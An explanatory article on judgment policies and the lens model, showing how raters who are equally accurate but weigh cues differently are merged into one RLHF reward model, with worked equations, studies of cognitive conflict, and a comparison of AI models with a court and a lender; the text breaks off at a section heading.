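# Aggregating Evaluators Who Are Equally Accurate but Judge Differently

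## What is a judgment policy, and how do many raters' labels become one reward model?

A judgment policy is the stable rule a person uses to turn the observable features of a case into a judgment. Psychologists have studied such rules since the 1950s in doctors, judges, weather forecasters and others. This research now also applies to artificial intelligence, because companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters or evaluators, to compare the systems' answers, and then train the systems on the results. An AI model that does the same work is called an AI rater.

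Two raters can be equally accurate and still pay attention to different features of what they read. The usual training method keeps only their choices, not the rules that produced them. Understanding what is lost requires a way to describe a rater's rule and some idea of how the training works.

### The lens model

Most research on judgment policies starts from the lens model, a diagram that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study visual perception. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues trace the idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider.

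The left side of the diagram shows the criterion, which is what a person wants to know but cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's temperature or the severity of a disease. The right side shows the person's judgment of the criterion, and the middle shows the cues, the observable features the person uses to make that judgment. Lines run from the criterion to the cues and from the cues to the judgment, so the person sees the criterion only through the cues, as if through a lens.

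The lines on either side of a cue can differ in strength, since a person may ignore a good indicator or rely heavily on a poor one. No cue is a perfect indicator, so even an ideal judge makes mistakes. Cues also tend to correlate, and when two of them rise and fall together, a person can rely on either one and reach much the same judgment.

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, took the model from perception research and applied it to clinical psychologists in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe the study in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was each patient's score on a standard IQ test, and the cues were four features of the Rorschach responses. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the IQ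 scores was 0.47. Hammond also fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between the predicted and actual judgments was 0.85. So the clinicians were following rules regular enough for a simple equation to predict their judgments on new cases. Their rules differed, however, with some clinicians using cues that had no validity and others neglecting valid ones.

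Hammond's equation was a weighted sum:

$$J = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i x_i$$

$J$ is the judgment, for instance a score from 0 to 10. There are $k$ cues, and $x_i$ is the value of cue $i$ in a given case. The weight $b_i$ is how much the judgment changes when cue $i$ rises by one unit and the other cues stay fixed. The constant $b_0$ is the judgment the rater would give if every cue were zero. If a rater has $b_0 = 1$, $b_1 = 0.6$ and $b_2 = 0.2$, a case with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 10$ gets $1 + 3 + 2 = 6$. Researchers estimate the weights by regressing the rater's past judgments on the cue values, which they call policy capturing. The weights can be compared with one another only if the cues share a scale.

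The equation describes a person's judgments, which could come from a mental process quite different from computing this sum. Hammond later regretted relying so heavily on regression, since the lens model doesn't require it. Other researchers have captured judgment policies with simpler rules, some of which use a single cue. Still, the linear form makes it easiest to state what it means for two people to judge differently.

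### Two raters of medical answers

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI system's answers to medical questions are sound. Soundness is the criterion, and a panel of specialists could establish it by checking each answer at length. The company cannot afford that for every answer, so it hires raters who read quickly. The raters can use two cues, the quality of the evidence the answer cites ($x_1$) and the clarity of its reasoning ($x_2$), each on a scale from 0 to 10.

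Rater A looks only at the evidence, and rater B looks only at the reasoning. In the notation above, A has the weights $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, and B has $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 1$. With $b_0 = 0$ for both, A's judgment is $x_1$ and B's is $x_2$.

Both raters' approaches are defensible, but both can fail. One answer may cite excellent trials and draw the wrong conclusion from them, while another may argue clearly from a false premise. Few real raters are this extreme, although the studies that Dhami and Mumpower review often found that people gave most of the weight to a few cues and ignored some of the others.

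Both raters now compare two answers. The first cites three large trials but doesn't explain how they support its advice, so $x_1 = 9$ and $x_2 = 4$. The second relies on one old study but explains every step, so $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 8$. Rater A scores the answers 9 and 3 and picks the first, while Rater B scores them 4 and 8 and picks the second.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Choices like these are the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers turned to it because no one can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Each record contains a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these labels are judgments, unlike the labels in a mathematical dataset. Instructions, culture and time pressure shape them, and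 two reasonable raters may disagree.

From these records the developer trains a reward model, which is a model that gives any answer a single number as its score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

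Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the same prompt, $r(y)$ is the score of an answer, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first. If the scores are equal, this probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if the first answer scores 1 point higher, and to 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

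Training finds scores that fit the recorded choices. The loss for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss, so it is a logistic regression on score differences. Afterwards, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

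This kind of record doesn't include the rater's name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the formula's assumptions that a single scalar reward determines preferences and that there are no annotator effects, meaning that it doesn't matter who made the comparison. It does matter with raters A and B, whose comparison of the two medical answers adds two records with opposite choices. Taken alone, those records fit best when both answers have the same score, as they would if one undecided rater had chosen each answer once.

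Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a label without being an input to the reward model "hidden context". Their first example is the rater's identity, which is hidden because developers usually combine the labels anonymously. They prove that fitting one set of scores to such data amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work available up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note that alignment often still aggregates differing judgments into one preferred response or reward signal.

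### How the reward model steers training

The reward model is a means to an end. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then changes the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. A penalty on drifting too far from the starting model restrains the process. (Reinforcement learning has its own, unrelated use of the word "policy", for the model under training.)

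InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this method, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. What the reward model learns from its raters therefore affects how the language model answers questions that no rater considered. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. These are the same pairs, so they usually don't name the rater either.

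By 2026 this was one of several stages of training. Developers can reward correct results directly when a program can check them, as in mathematics and much of coding. They use preference data for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone and helpfulness. AI raters supply a large part of this data, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

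In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, an AI rater picks the better of two answers based on a written principle. Other developers give an AI rater a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, often with a numerical weight on each. Such a rubric is very nearly a linear judgment policy written in advance.

Paid workers still help improve Anthropic's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The split between human and AI preference data behind the leading models is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. This is a practitioner's impression, and it treats human raters as a single source whose errors average out. Raters A and B are a reason to doubt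 that, because they differ systematically and more labels from each would not remove the difference.

### Accuracy, agreement and similarity of policy

Accuracy, agreement and policy similarity are easily confused, but they can vary independently. Accuracy is the match between a rater's judgments and the criterion. The older literature calls it achievement and usually measures it as a correlation. Agreement is the match between two raters' judgments, regardless of the criterion. Policy similarity, written $G$, is the correlation between the judgments that two raters' fitted policies predict.

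Two raters' accuracy does not determine how often they agree, even when they are equally accurate. Suppose A and B each sort ten medical answers into sound and unsound, and each gets eight right. If they are wrong about the same two answers, they agree on all ten. If they have no mistakes in common, they agree on only six. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either, because two raters can make all the same mistakes.

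Agreement is also weak evidence that raters share a policy. Dhami and Mumpower use the term "false agreement" for judges who reach similar judgments by different policies because the cues correlate. For example, A and B will rarely differ on a batch in which the well-cited answers are also the clearly reasoned ones, even though they use no cue in common.

$G$ still has this problem in part. Since A's policy predicts $x_1$ and B's predicts $x_2$, $G$ for these two raters equals the correlation between the two cues in the batch. It is 0.9 if the cues correlate at 0.9, and zero if they are uncorrelated. A high $G$ therefore shows only that two policies give similar results on those particular items. Testing whether the weights match requires items on which the cues differ.

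In the reverse case, false disagreement, two raters can hold the same policy and still differ because one or both apply it unevenly. A rater's consistency, written $R$, is how closely their judgments follow their own fitted policy. Earlier authors call this cognitive control. Agreement therefore depends on both the similarity of the policies and each rater's consistency, and researchers who study conflict between judges have expressed this relation as an equation.

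Accuracy is the only one of these quantities that requires a criterion, and often none is available. In a second study from Hammond's group, clinicians used psychological tests to judge how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. Hammond had no objective outcome to check the judgments against, so he could compare a medic's policy with a psychologist's but could not say which was right.

Much preference data is in the same position. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The gap between agreement and correctness is easy to miss because developers commonly report a reward model's "accuracy" as the share of new comparisons in which it ranks the two answers as the rater did. In the terms used above, that is agreement with the raters, so a reward model that reproduces their shared mistakes scores well.

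## How can raters who weigh cues differently be equally accurate?

Raters A and B each ignore the cue that the other relies on, yet both can be highly accurate. One reason is that correlated cues can stand in for one another. The other is that accuracy falls only slowly as a rater's weights move away from the best ones. Psychologists call this the flat maximum, and it applies even when the cues are unrelated.

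### Redundant cues

Suppose the soundness of a medical answer is the sum of the two cues, evidence and reasoning: $Y = x_1 + x_2$. No real criterion is this simple, but the example allows an exact calculation. Let both cues have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them.

Rater A's judgment is $x_1$. Its covariance with the criterion is $1 + \rho$, because $x_1$ has covariance 1 with itself and $\rho$ with $x_2$. The variance of the criterion is $2 + 2\rho$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives A's accuracy:

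$$\text{corr}(x_1, Y) = \frac{1 + \rho}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

B's accuracy is the same because the criterion weights the cues equally. If the cues correlate at 0.8, each rater's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. The raters correlate with each other at 0.8, as the cues do, so each rater correlates more strongly with the criterion than with the other rater.

The same holds for comparisons. If the cues follow a normal distribution, two scores that correlate at $r$ put a random pair of answers in the same order with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. So A and B are each right on about 90% of pairs and agree on about 80%. These percentages are consistent because A and B are never both wrong. When both cues favor the same answer, their sum does too, so both raters are right. On the 20% of pairs where the raters disagree, the cues conflict and exactly one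 rater is right, which adds 10 percentage points to each rater's accuracy.

| Correlation between cues | Accuracy of each rater | Correlation between raters | Pairs each gets right | Pairs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 67% | 33% |

A and B are equally accurate in every row because each uses one half of the criterion. The redundancy between the cues determines how accurate they are and how much they appear to agree. When the cues are uncorrelated, A and B agree only half the time, as expected by chance, although each is still right three times out of four. Their accuracy on one batch of answers is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on a batch in which the cues are less correlated.

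### The flat maximum

Most raters are less extreme than A and B and use several cues in differing proportions. Suppose the best weights for three cues are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rater gives all three the same weight. If the cues are standardized and uncorrelated, the correlation between the two weighted sums is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

where $w_i$ are the best weights and $v_i$ the rater's. Here it comes to $0.333 / (0.616 \times 0.577)$, or 0.94. If each pair of cues correlates at 0.5, the result is 0.98, since each cue then carries some of the information in the others.

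The rater's accuracy is this correlation multiplied by the accuracy of the best weights. If the best weights have an accuracy of 0.60, as they might for a criterion that is hard to predict, equal weights have an accuracy of 0.56 with uncorrelated cues and 0.59 with correlated ones. The rater loses very little accuracy despite giving the third cue well over one and a half times its proper weight.

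The loss is small because the expression above is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, and a cosine barely changes near zero degrees. It is 0.98 at 10 degrees, 0.94 at 20 and 0.87 at 30.

Two raters can also miss the best weights in opposite directions. Suppose the best weights are now equal, but rater C uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while rater D uses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the cues are uncorrelated, each rater's scores correlate at 0.94 with the best judgment, so C and D are equally accurate, but their scores correlate at only 0.76 with each other. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the correlation between C's and D's scores rises to 0.93, and someone who saw only those scores might well conclude that the two raters judge alike.

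*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives a general estimate of how much accuracy is lost by weighting cues equally. Suppose a forecaster gives each of $k$ uncorrelated cues a weight of 0.5, when the true weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper puts the expected loss at $k/96$ of the criterion's variance, but the integral behind that figure leaves out the probability density, and the correct value is $k/48$. For three cues this is about 6% of the variance, which is still modest.

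The argument requires that every weight have the right sign and that the cues share a scale. It also works best when the cues correlate positively. When they correlate negatively, as in the last row of the table, good evidence tends to come with unclear reasoning, and which answer ranks highest depends heavily on the weights.

### Random and equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of how much weights matter. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan took five prediction problems on which researchers had already measured human judges' performance. For each problem, they drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, fixing only the signs, and applied each set to every case. The table shows the average correlation with the criterion.

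| What the judges predicted | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
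| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The second column of figures comes from policy capturing. An equation using the judge's own weights predicted better than the judge in all five problems, presumably because it applied those weights the same way every time. But random weights with the correct signs did about as well as the judge's own. So the equations' advantage came mostly from consistency, and the sizes of the judges' weights contributed little.

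If random weights can match an expert's accuracy, experts who use quite different weights can easily match one another's. But the flat maximum has limits. Predictions of the students' grades correlated 0.51 with the actual grades when the weights were random and 0.69 when they were the best possible. Part of this gap arose because the researchers fitted the best weights to the same students whose grades they were predicting. When they tested regression weights on students left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.57, slightly below that of equal weights.

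Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the exercise with hiring data. Psychologists with doctorates had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each an overall rating. In three samples, one from a financial company and two from a food retailer, the overall ratings correlated with a supervisor's later rating of job performance at 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13. Random positive weights, applied consistently to the seven qualities, produced average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. They beat the psychologists in 77% of 10,000 simulations in the first sample and in every simulation in the other two.

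When Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for every candidate, the averages fell to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12. In the retailer's samples, these random weights were about as accurate as the experts. Yu and Kuncel conclude that experts lose accuracy mainly by combining information inconsistently.

That may be unfair to the individual psychologists. Between 23 and 30 of them worked on each sample, and few rated enough candidates to be analyzed separately, so the study has only one accuracy figure for each group. If one psychologist valued leadership and another valued communication, the group would look erratic even if each of them was perfectly consistent. Differences in severity would have the same effect, so the data can't distinguish inconsistent psychologists from consistent ones who differ from each other.

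### Why judges agree even when their weights differ

High agreement among experts is common. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. It is tempting to infer that such experts weigh the evidence alike. Broomell and Budescu worked out when the inference holds by deriving the correlation between two judges from five factors:

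- the average correlation between the cues, $\rho_c$
- the number of cues
- the correlation between the two judges' weights
- how unevenly each judge spreads weight over the cues
- the noise in each judge's ratings, as a ratio $\delta$ of noise variance to the variance of the noise-free judgment

The first three factors raise the correlation between judges and the last two lower it. For judges who are equally noisy and spread their weights equally unevenly, the equation simplifies to

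$$r = \frac{\rho_c + (1 - \rho_c)\sum_i w_i w'_i}{\left[\rho_c + (1 - \rho_c)\sum_i w_i^2\right](1 + \delta)}$$

where $w_i$ and $w'_i$ are the two judges' weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The number of cues and both facts about the weights enter through the sums. Raters A and B have no cue in common, so $\sum w_i w'_i = 0$, while $\sum w_i^2 = 1$ for each. Without noise the equation gives $r = \rho_c$, the 0.80 found above. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance in each rater's scores, $\delta$ is 1/9 and the correlation drops to 0.72.

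The weights appear only in terms multiplied by $1 - \rho_c$. As the cues become more correlated, those terms shrink and the weights matter less. Broomell and Budescu find that, over most plausible values, the correlation between cues affects agreement more than either the similarity or the unevenness of the weights does, and that this difference grows with the number of cues. They conclude that judges usually don't need similar weights to agree closely. They also cite a 1974 study by Hillel Einhorn, who found large differences in how expert pathologists weighted the features of biopsy slides.

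They tested the equation on 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. Four groups received different sets of statistics. The equation predicted average correlations between judges of 0.72, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.60, and the observed correlations were 0.66, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.61. Agreement was highest in the group with the most redundant statistics and lowest in the group with the least redundant ones. The test was small and fairly undemanding, since the equation used weights and noise levels estimated from the same people's judgments. The results do suggest that the equation's simplifications, such as using a single average correlation for all the cues, introduce little error.

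People who rely on experts do not seem to allow for redundancy. In *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, Budescu and Yu (2007) found across three studies that agreement among advisors was one of the best predictors of a decision maker's confidence, but the correlation between the cues had no effect on confidence.

### What averaging gains

Raters who make different mistakes are more useful together than raters who make the same ones. The average of A's and B's scores is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, exactly half the criterion, so its accuracy is 1. This perfect result depends on an example without noise and without any cue that both raters miss. For any two raters with the same accuracy $v$ and the same spread of scores, whose judgments correlate at $r$, the accuracy of the average is

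$$v\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + r}}$$

This is the two-rater case of a formula by Robin Hogarth that Broomell and Budescu use. If each rater's accuracy is 0.60, the accuracy of their average is 0.62 when their ratings correlate at 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.77 at 0.2. Averaging A with an equally accurate rater may therefore improve accuracy a good deal if that rater weighs the cues differently, but it adds almost nothing if the two weigh them alike.

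The same logic applies to large panels. Ten raters who correlate at 0.8 carry as much information as 1.2 independent raters, and adding more raters like them would never raise that figure above 1.25. At a correlation of 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent raters.

Averaging equally accurate raters cannot lower this kind of accuracy, but it gains nothing if their judgments are identical. When raters are unequally accurate, the average can be less accurate than the better rater alone. For example, if one rater's accuracy is 0.60, another's is 0.10 and their judgments are uncorrelated, the average has an accuracy of 0.49. Averaging also cannot add a cue that neither rater uses. It suits criteria that let strengths make up for weaknesses. If an answer is sound only when both its evidence and its reasoning are good, an answer with perfect citations and worthless reasoning is unsound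 but still gets an average of 5 out of 10.

The gain also depends on having scores to average. In the earlier comparison of two medical answers, the raters' scores average 6.5 for the first answer and 5.5 for the second. If soundness is the sum of the cues, the first answer is better. If we had only the raters' choices, each answer would get one vote and the result would be a tie.

### AI models compared with a court and a lender

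Most of this evidence concerns people, but policy capturing also works on AI models. Weller and Barkett (2026) used it in *Whose Alignment?* to compare language models with two organizations whose past decisions are on record.

One was the European Court of Human Rights. The sample was 1,000 decisions under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. An AI model coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay or problems with access to counsel. Ten models then decided the cases. Weller and Barkett fitted one regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, and used the cosine between the two sets of weights to measure how closely they matched. A cosine of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they are opposed.

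The cosines ran from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and four of the ten models scored near or below zero. When the prompt described how heavily the court weighs each cue, GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Across the ten models and three prompting conditions, the cosine correlated with accuracy at 0.85, so models that weighed the cues more like the court tended to predict its decisions better.

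The flat maximum applies only near the best weights, so this result is not evidence against it. A model with a cosine of zero is 90 degrees away, which means many of its weights are badly wrong or have the wrong sign, and its accuracy ought to suffer. The correlation of 0.85 also rests on 30 points from only ten models, so the points are not independent. And GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest cosine, also coded the features, which may have helped it.

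The study doesn't show whether the best models judge alike. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast each had a cosine of 0.84 with the court, but two sets of weights that close to a third can have a cosine with each other as low as 0.42. The cosine also doesn't account for correlations between cues. The cosine between raters A and B is always zero, even when the cues correlate at 0.8 and the raters' policy similarity $G$ is therefore also 0.8. So a low cosine can exaggerate how differently two raters would judge actual cases.

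The other organization was a German lender, whose records describe 1,000 borrowers by 20 cues and classify each as a good or bad risk. Weller and Barkett compared five models on a balanced set of 600 cases. The cosines between the models' weights and the lender's ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. The models' accuracy ranged from 44% to 54%, while a regression on the lender's own decisions reached 72%. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks, yet their accuracies were similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%.

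Weller and Barkett take this as a case of very different policies behind nearly identical accuracy, but it is a weak one. In a set with equal numbers of good and bad risks, anyone whose decisions are unrelated to the truth will be right about half the time, whether they approve 5% of applicants or 95%. Redundancy and the flat maximum explain how raters with different policies can be equally good, but these models were about equally bad. Across the five models, cosine and accuracy correlated at 0.77, but without GPT-5.4-nano the correlation was 0.36. A proper test would take raters who are matched on accuracy and well above chance, and compare their policies with one another.

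The credit data illustrate why weights can matter even when accuracy does not depend on them. The lender's policy put 16% of its weight on personal status and sex and 13% on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. The models put an average of 8% and 11% on the same cues. Discrimination law may forbid a lender to use such cues, so two policies could be equally accurate but only one of them lawful.

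## What did experiments on cognitive conflict find?

Raters A and B both aim to rate medical answers correctly, and neither gains when the other is wrong. They still disagree whenever an answer has strong evidence but weak reasoning, or the reverse. In 1965 Kenneth Hammond called this kind of disagreement cognitive conflict and argued that psychologists should study it in its own right. Social psychologists at the time tended to look for the source of a conflict in the parties' motives and values. Hammond proposed that people with the same goal and no conflicting interests can disagree only because they use the same cues differently.

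Dhami and Mumpower list four ways cognitive conflict can arise. Two people may give the cues different weights. They may also assume different relations between a cue and the criterion, as when one rater thinks longer answers are always better and another thinks so only up to a point. They may combine the cues by different rules, as when one adds them up and the other rejects any answer that fails on one of them. One or both may also apply their policy inconsistently.

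### The experiment

*Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes the two stages of Hammond's standard experiment. In the training stage, two participants work separately on a series of cases. The experimenter sets the correct answers so that each participant learns to rely on a different cue. In an early study by Todd, Hammond and Wilkins, the participants estimated the "level of democratic institutions" in a nation. The cues were how free the nation's elections were and how far the state controlled individuals.

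In the conflict stage, the experimenter brings the two together, doesn't tell them that they have learned different policies, and asks them to cooperate on new cases. These cases usually follow a rule that neither participant has learned. Each case has four steps:

1. Each participant studies the cues and makes a judgment alone.
2. The participants tell each other their judgments. If these differ, they discuss the case until they reach a joint judgment.
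3. Each participant reconsiders and makes a second judgment, which the other doesn't see.
4. The experimenter reveals the correct answer.

The difference between the two initial judgments measures the conflict. The distance from a participant's initial judgment to the joint one measures how far that participant gave way, and the private revision shows whether their own view changed. For example, if one participant says 3 and the other says 7, they settle on 5, and each then privately writes down their own initial number, they have compromised without changing their minds.

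Wharton (1966), in *Compromise, Learning and Cognitive Change as a Function of Induced Cognitive Conflict*, used a variant of this procedure with 60 students. The students judged the level of racial integration in 20 communities on a nine-point scale, using education, housing and job opportunities as cues. The correct answers were invented and correlated at 0.91 with job opportunities but only weakly with the other two cues. A screen kept partners from seeing each other's answer sheets.

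Wharton paired each student with a confederate, who disagreed by 2, 3 or 4 points on 12 communities and agreed on the other eight. Both the size of the disagreement and whether the confederate repeated it affected how much the pairs compromised. This design gave Wharton exact control over the amount of conflict. But the disagreements were fixed amounts, not the result of a judgment policy, so the students could not learn how their partner used the cues.

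### An equation for agreement

Once researchers have fitted a policy to each person's judgments, they can calculate how much of a disagreement comes from the policies and how much from uneven use of them. The formula is a version of the lens model equation, which Hammond's group introduced in 1964 and Ledyard Tucker simplified the same year:

$$r_A = G R_1 R_2 + C\sqrt{1 - R_1^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_2^2}$$

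Here $r_A$ is agreement, $G$ is policy similarity, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two raters' consistencies, expressed as correlations. The new term, $C$, is the correlation between the two raters' residuals, which are the parts of their judgments that their fitted policies do not predict.

The equation follows from splitting each rater's judgments into a part predicted from the cues and a residual. If all the quantities are standardized, the predicted part has weight $R$ and the residual has weight $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. The raters' predicted parts correlate at $G$ and their residuals at $C$. Regression leaves residuals uncorrelated with the cues, so neither rater's residual correlates with the other's predicted part, and the equation has no other terms.

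$C$ can be positive if both raters respond to something that the researcher did not record, such as an answer's tone. With $R = 0.7$ for both raters and $C = 0.4$, the second term adds 0.20 to their agreement. According to *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021), this term is usually small enough to ignore. Without it, agreement is the product of $G$, $R_1$ and $R_2$.

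Very different pairs of raters can have almost the same product. The table compares two raters who apply the same policy inconsistently with two who apply different policies consistently. The last two columns show what would happen if either the inconsistency or the difference in policy disappeared.

| Pair | $G$ | $R$ of each rater | Agreement | Agreement if both were perfectly consistent | Agreement if their policies matched |
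|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy, applied unevenly | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.490 | 1.00 | 0.490 |
| Different policies, applied steadily | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.486 | 0.60 | 0.810 |

The agreement figures alone don't show how the two pairs differ. Helping raters to be more consistent could bring the uneven pair into full agreement, but the steady pair could not get beyond 0.60 unless at least one policy changed.

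The equation for correlated experts in the previous section has the same structure. There, dividing by $1 + \delta$ has the effect of multiplying by $R_1R_2$, and the rest of the fraction is $G$.

The uneven pair is a case of false disagreement. False agreement can happen by luck on a single item, when a rater departs from their own policy and lands on the other's judgment. When $C$ is zero, such luck cannot produce high agreement over many items, because inconsistency can only lower the correlation. Correlated cues can produce high agreement over many items because they raise $G$.

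Consistency in real work can be quite low. Doherty and colleagues describe a study of 16 insurance agency managers who judged job applicants from case files. The managers' consistency, tested on new cases, ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The judgments of two managers with identical policies would correlate at only 0.49 if both were at the top of this range and at 0.20 if both were at the bottom. These figures may understate the managers' true consistency, because each file contained 66 cues and the study used only 200 files to estimate the policies.

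A low $R$ can also mean that the fitted policy is too simple. If a rater rejects every answer that contains a dangerous error, however good the rest is, a weighted sum will predict that rater's judgments poorly even if the rater applies the rule consistently. Showing the same item twice helps distinguish this from inconsistency, since a rater with a steady but complicated rule will give the same judgment both times.

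### Why disagreement persisted

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer ran many of these experiments and reviewed the field in 1976. The most surprising result was that when pairs who wanted to agree worked together over many cases, their policies became more similar but their judgments remained almost as far apart as before. This happened because each participant also became less consistent.

For example, suppose a pair starts with $G = 0.4$ and a consistency of 0.95 each, and ends with $G = 0.9$ and a consistency of 0.65 each. Their agreement rises only from 0.36 to 0.38, although they now have nearly the same policy. Brehmer's explanation was that people give up their old policy faster than they take up a new one, so in between they don't follow any policy closely.

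Brehmer found that inconsistency accounted for more of the lasting conflict than differences in policy did. The participants initially disagreed because their training had given them different policies.

Inconsistency also makes it harder for people to understand each other. In another experiment from Hammond's group, participants learned to predict their partner's judgments, and they did better when the partner was more consistent. Brehmer and Hammond thought that a person who sees no system in an opponent's judgments will usually conclude that the opponent is incompetent or has hidden motives, so a conflict that began over cue weights can turn into one about character.

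Participants seem to have changed their policies mainly to be accurate and only secondarily to please their partner. When one partner had learned the correct policy and the task was highly predictable, the other learned it too. When the task was less predictable, both at first relied less on their own policies, and then feedback led the one with the correct policy back to it. Andersson and Brehmer (1979) later found that people changed their policies no more when learning with a partner than when learning alone.

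The evidence on compromise is less clear. Brehmer found that participants may compromise when they get no feedback, since splitting the difference ends the argument and nobody can see whether it reduces accuracy. But Todd, Hammond and Wilkins reported more compromise when feedback was unambiguous in their study of democratic institutions.

### Correlated cues and unpredictable tasks

The task also affects how much people agree. Brehmer (1975) compared tasks with correlated and uncorrelated cues. Pairs agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though their policies had converged less. Correlated cues are redundant, so partners who weight them differently still give similar judgments, and each is right often enough that neither the feedback nor the other person provides much reason to change. Mumpower and Hammond (1974) wrote that correlated cues impede learning from another person, because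 two people who seem to agree have little reason to find out how the other thinks.

Pairs agreed less in unpredictable tasks, where even the best use of the cues leaves large errors. Their policies differed no more than in predictable tasks, but people applied them less consistently. Brehmer suggested that people keep adjusting their policies in the hope of doing better, and that the feedback is too noisy for them to see whether an adjustment has helped. Tasks in which a cue has a curved relation to the criterion had a similar effect, probably because such relations are harder to learn and apply.

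James Holzworth found the same pattern in 1983. Pairs agreed more on a predictable task, but their policies were no more similar. Adding a mediator did not affect agreement. If the pattern also holds for people who rate AI outputs, they will agree less on difficult prompts than on easy ones even when their policies are the same on both. Low agreement on difficult prompts would therefore be weak evidence that the raters hold different views about them.

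### Does feedback about weights help?

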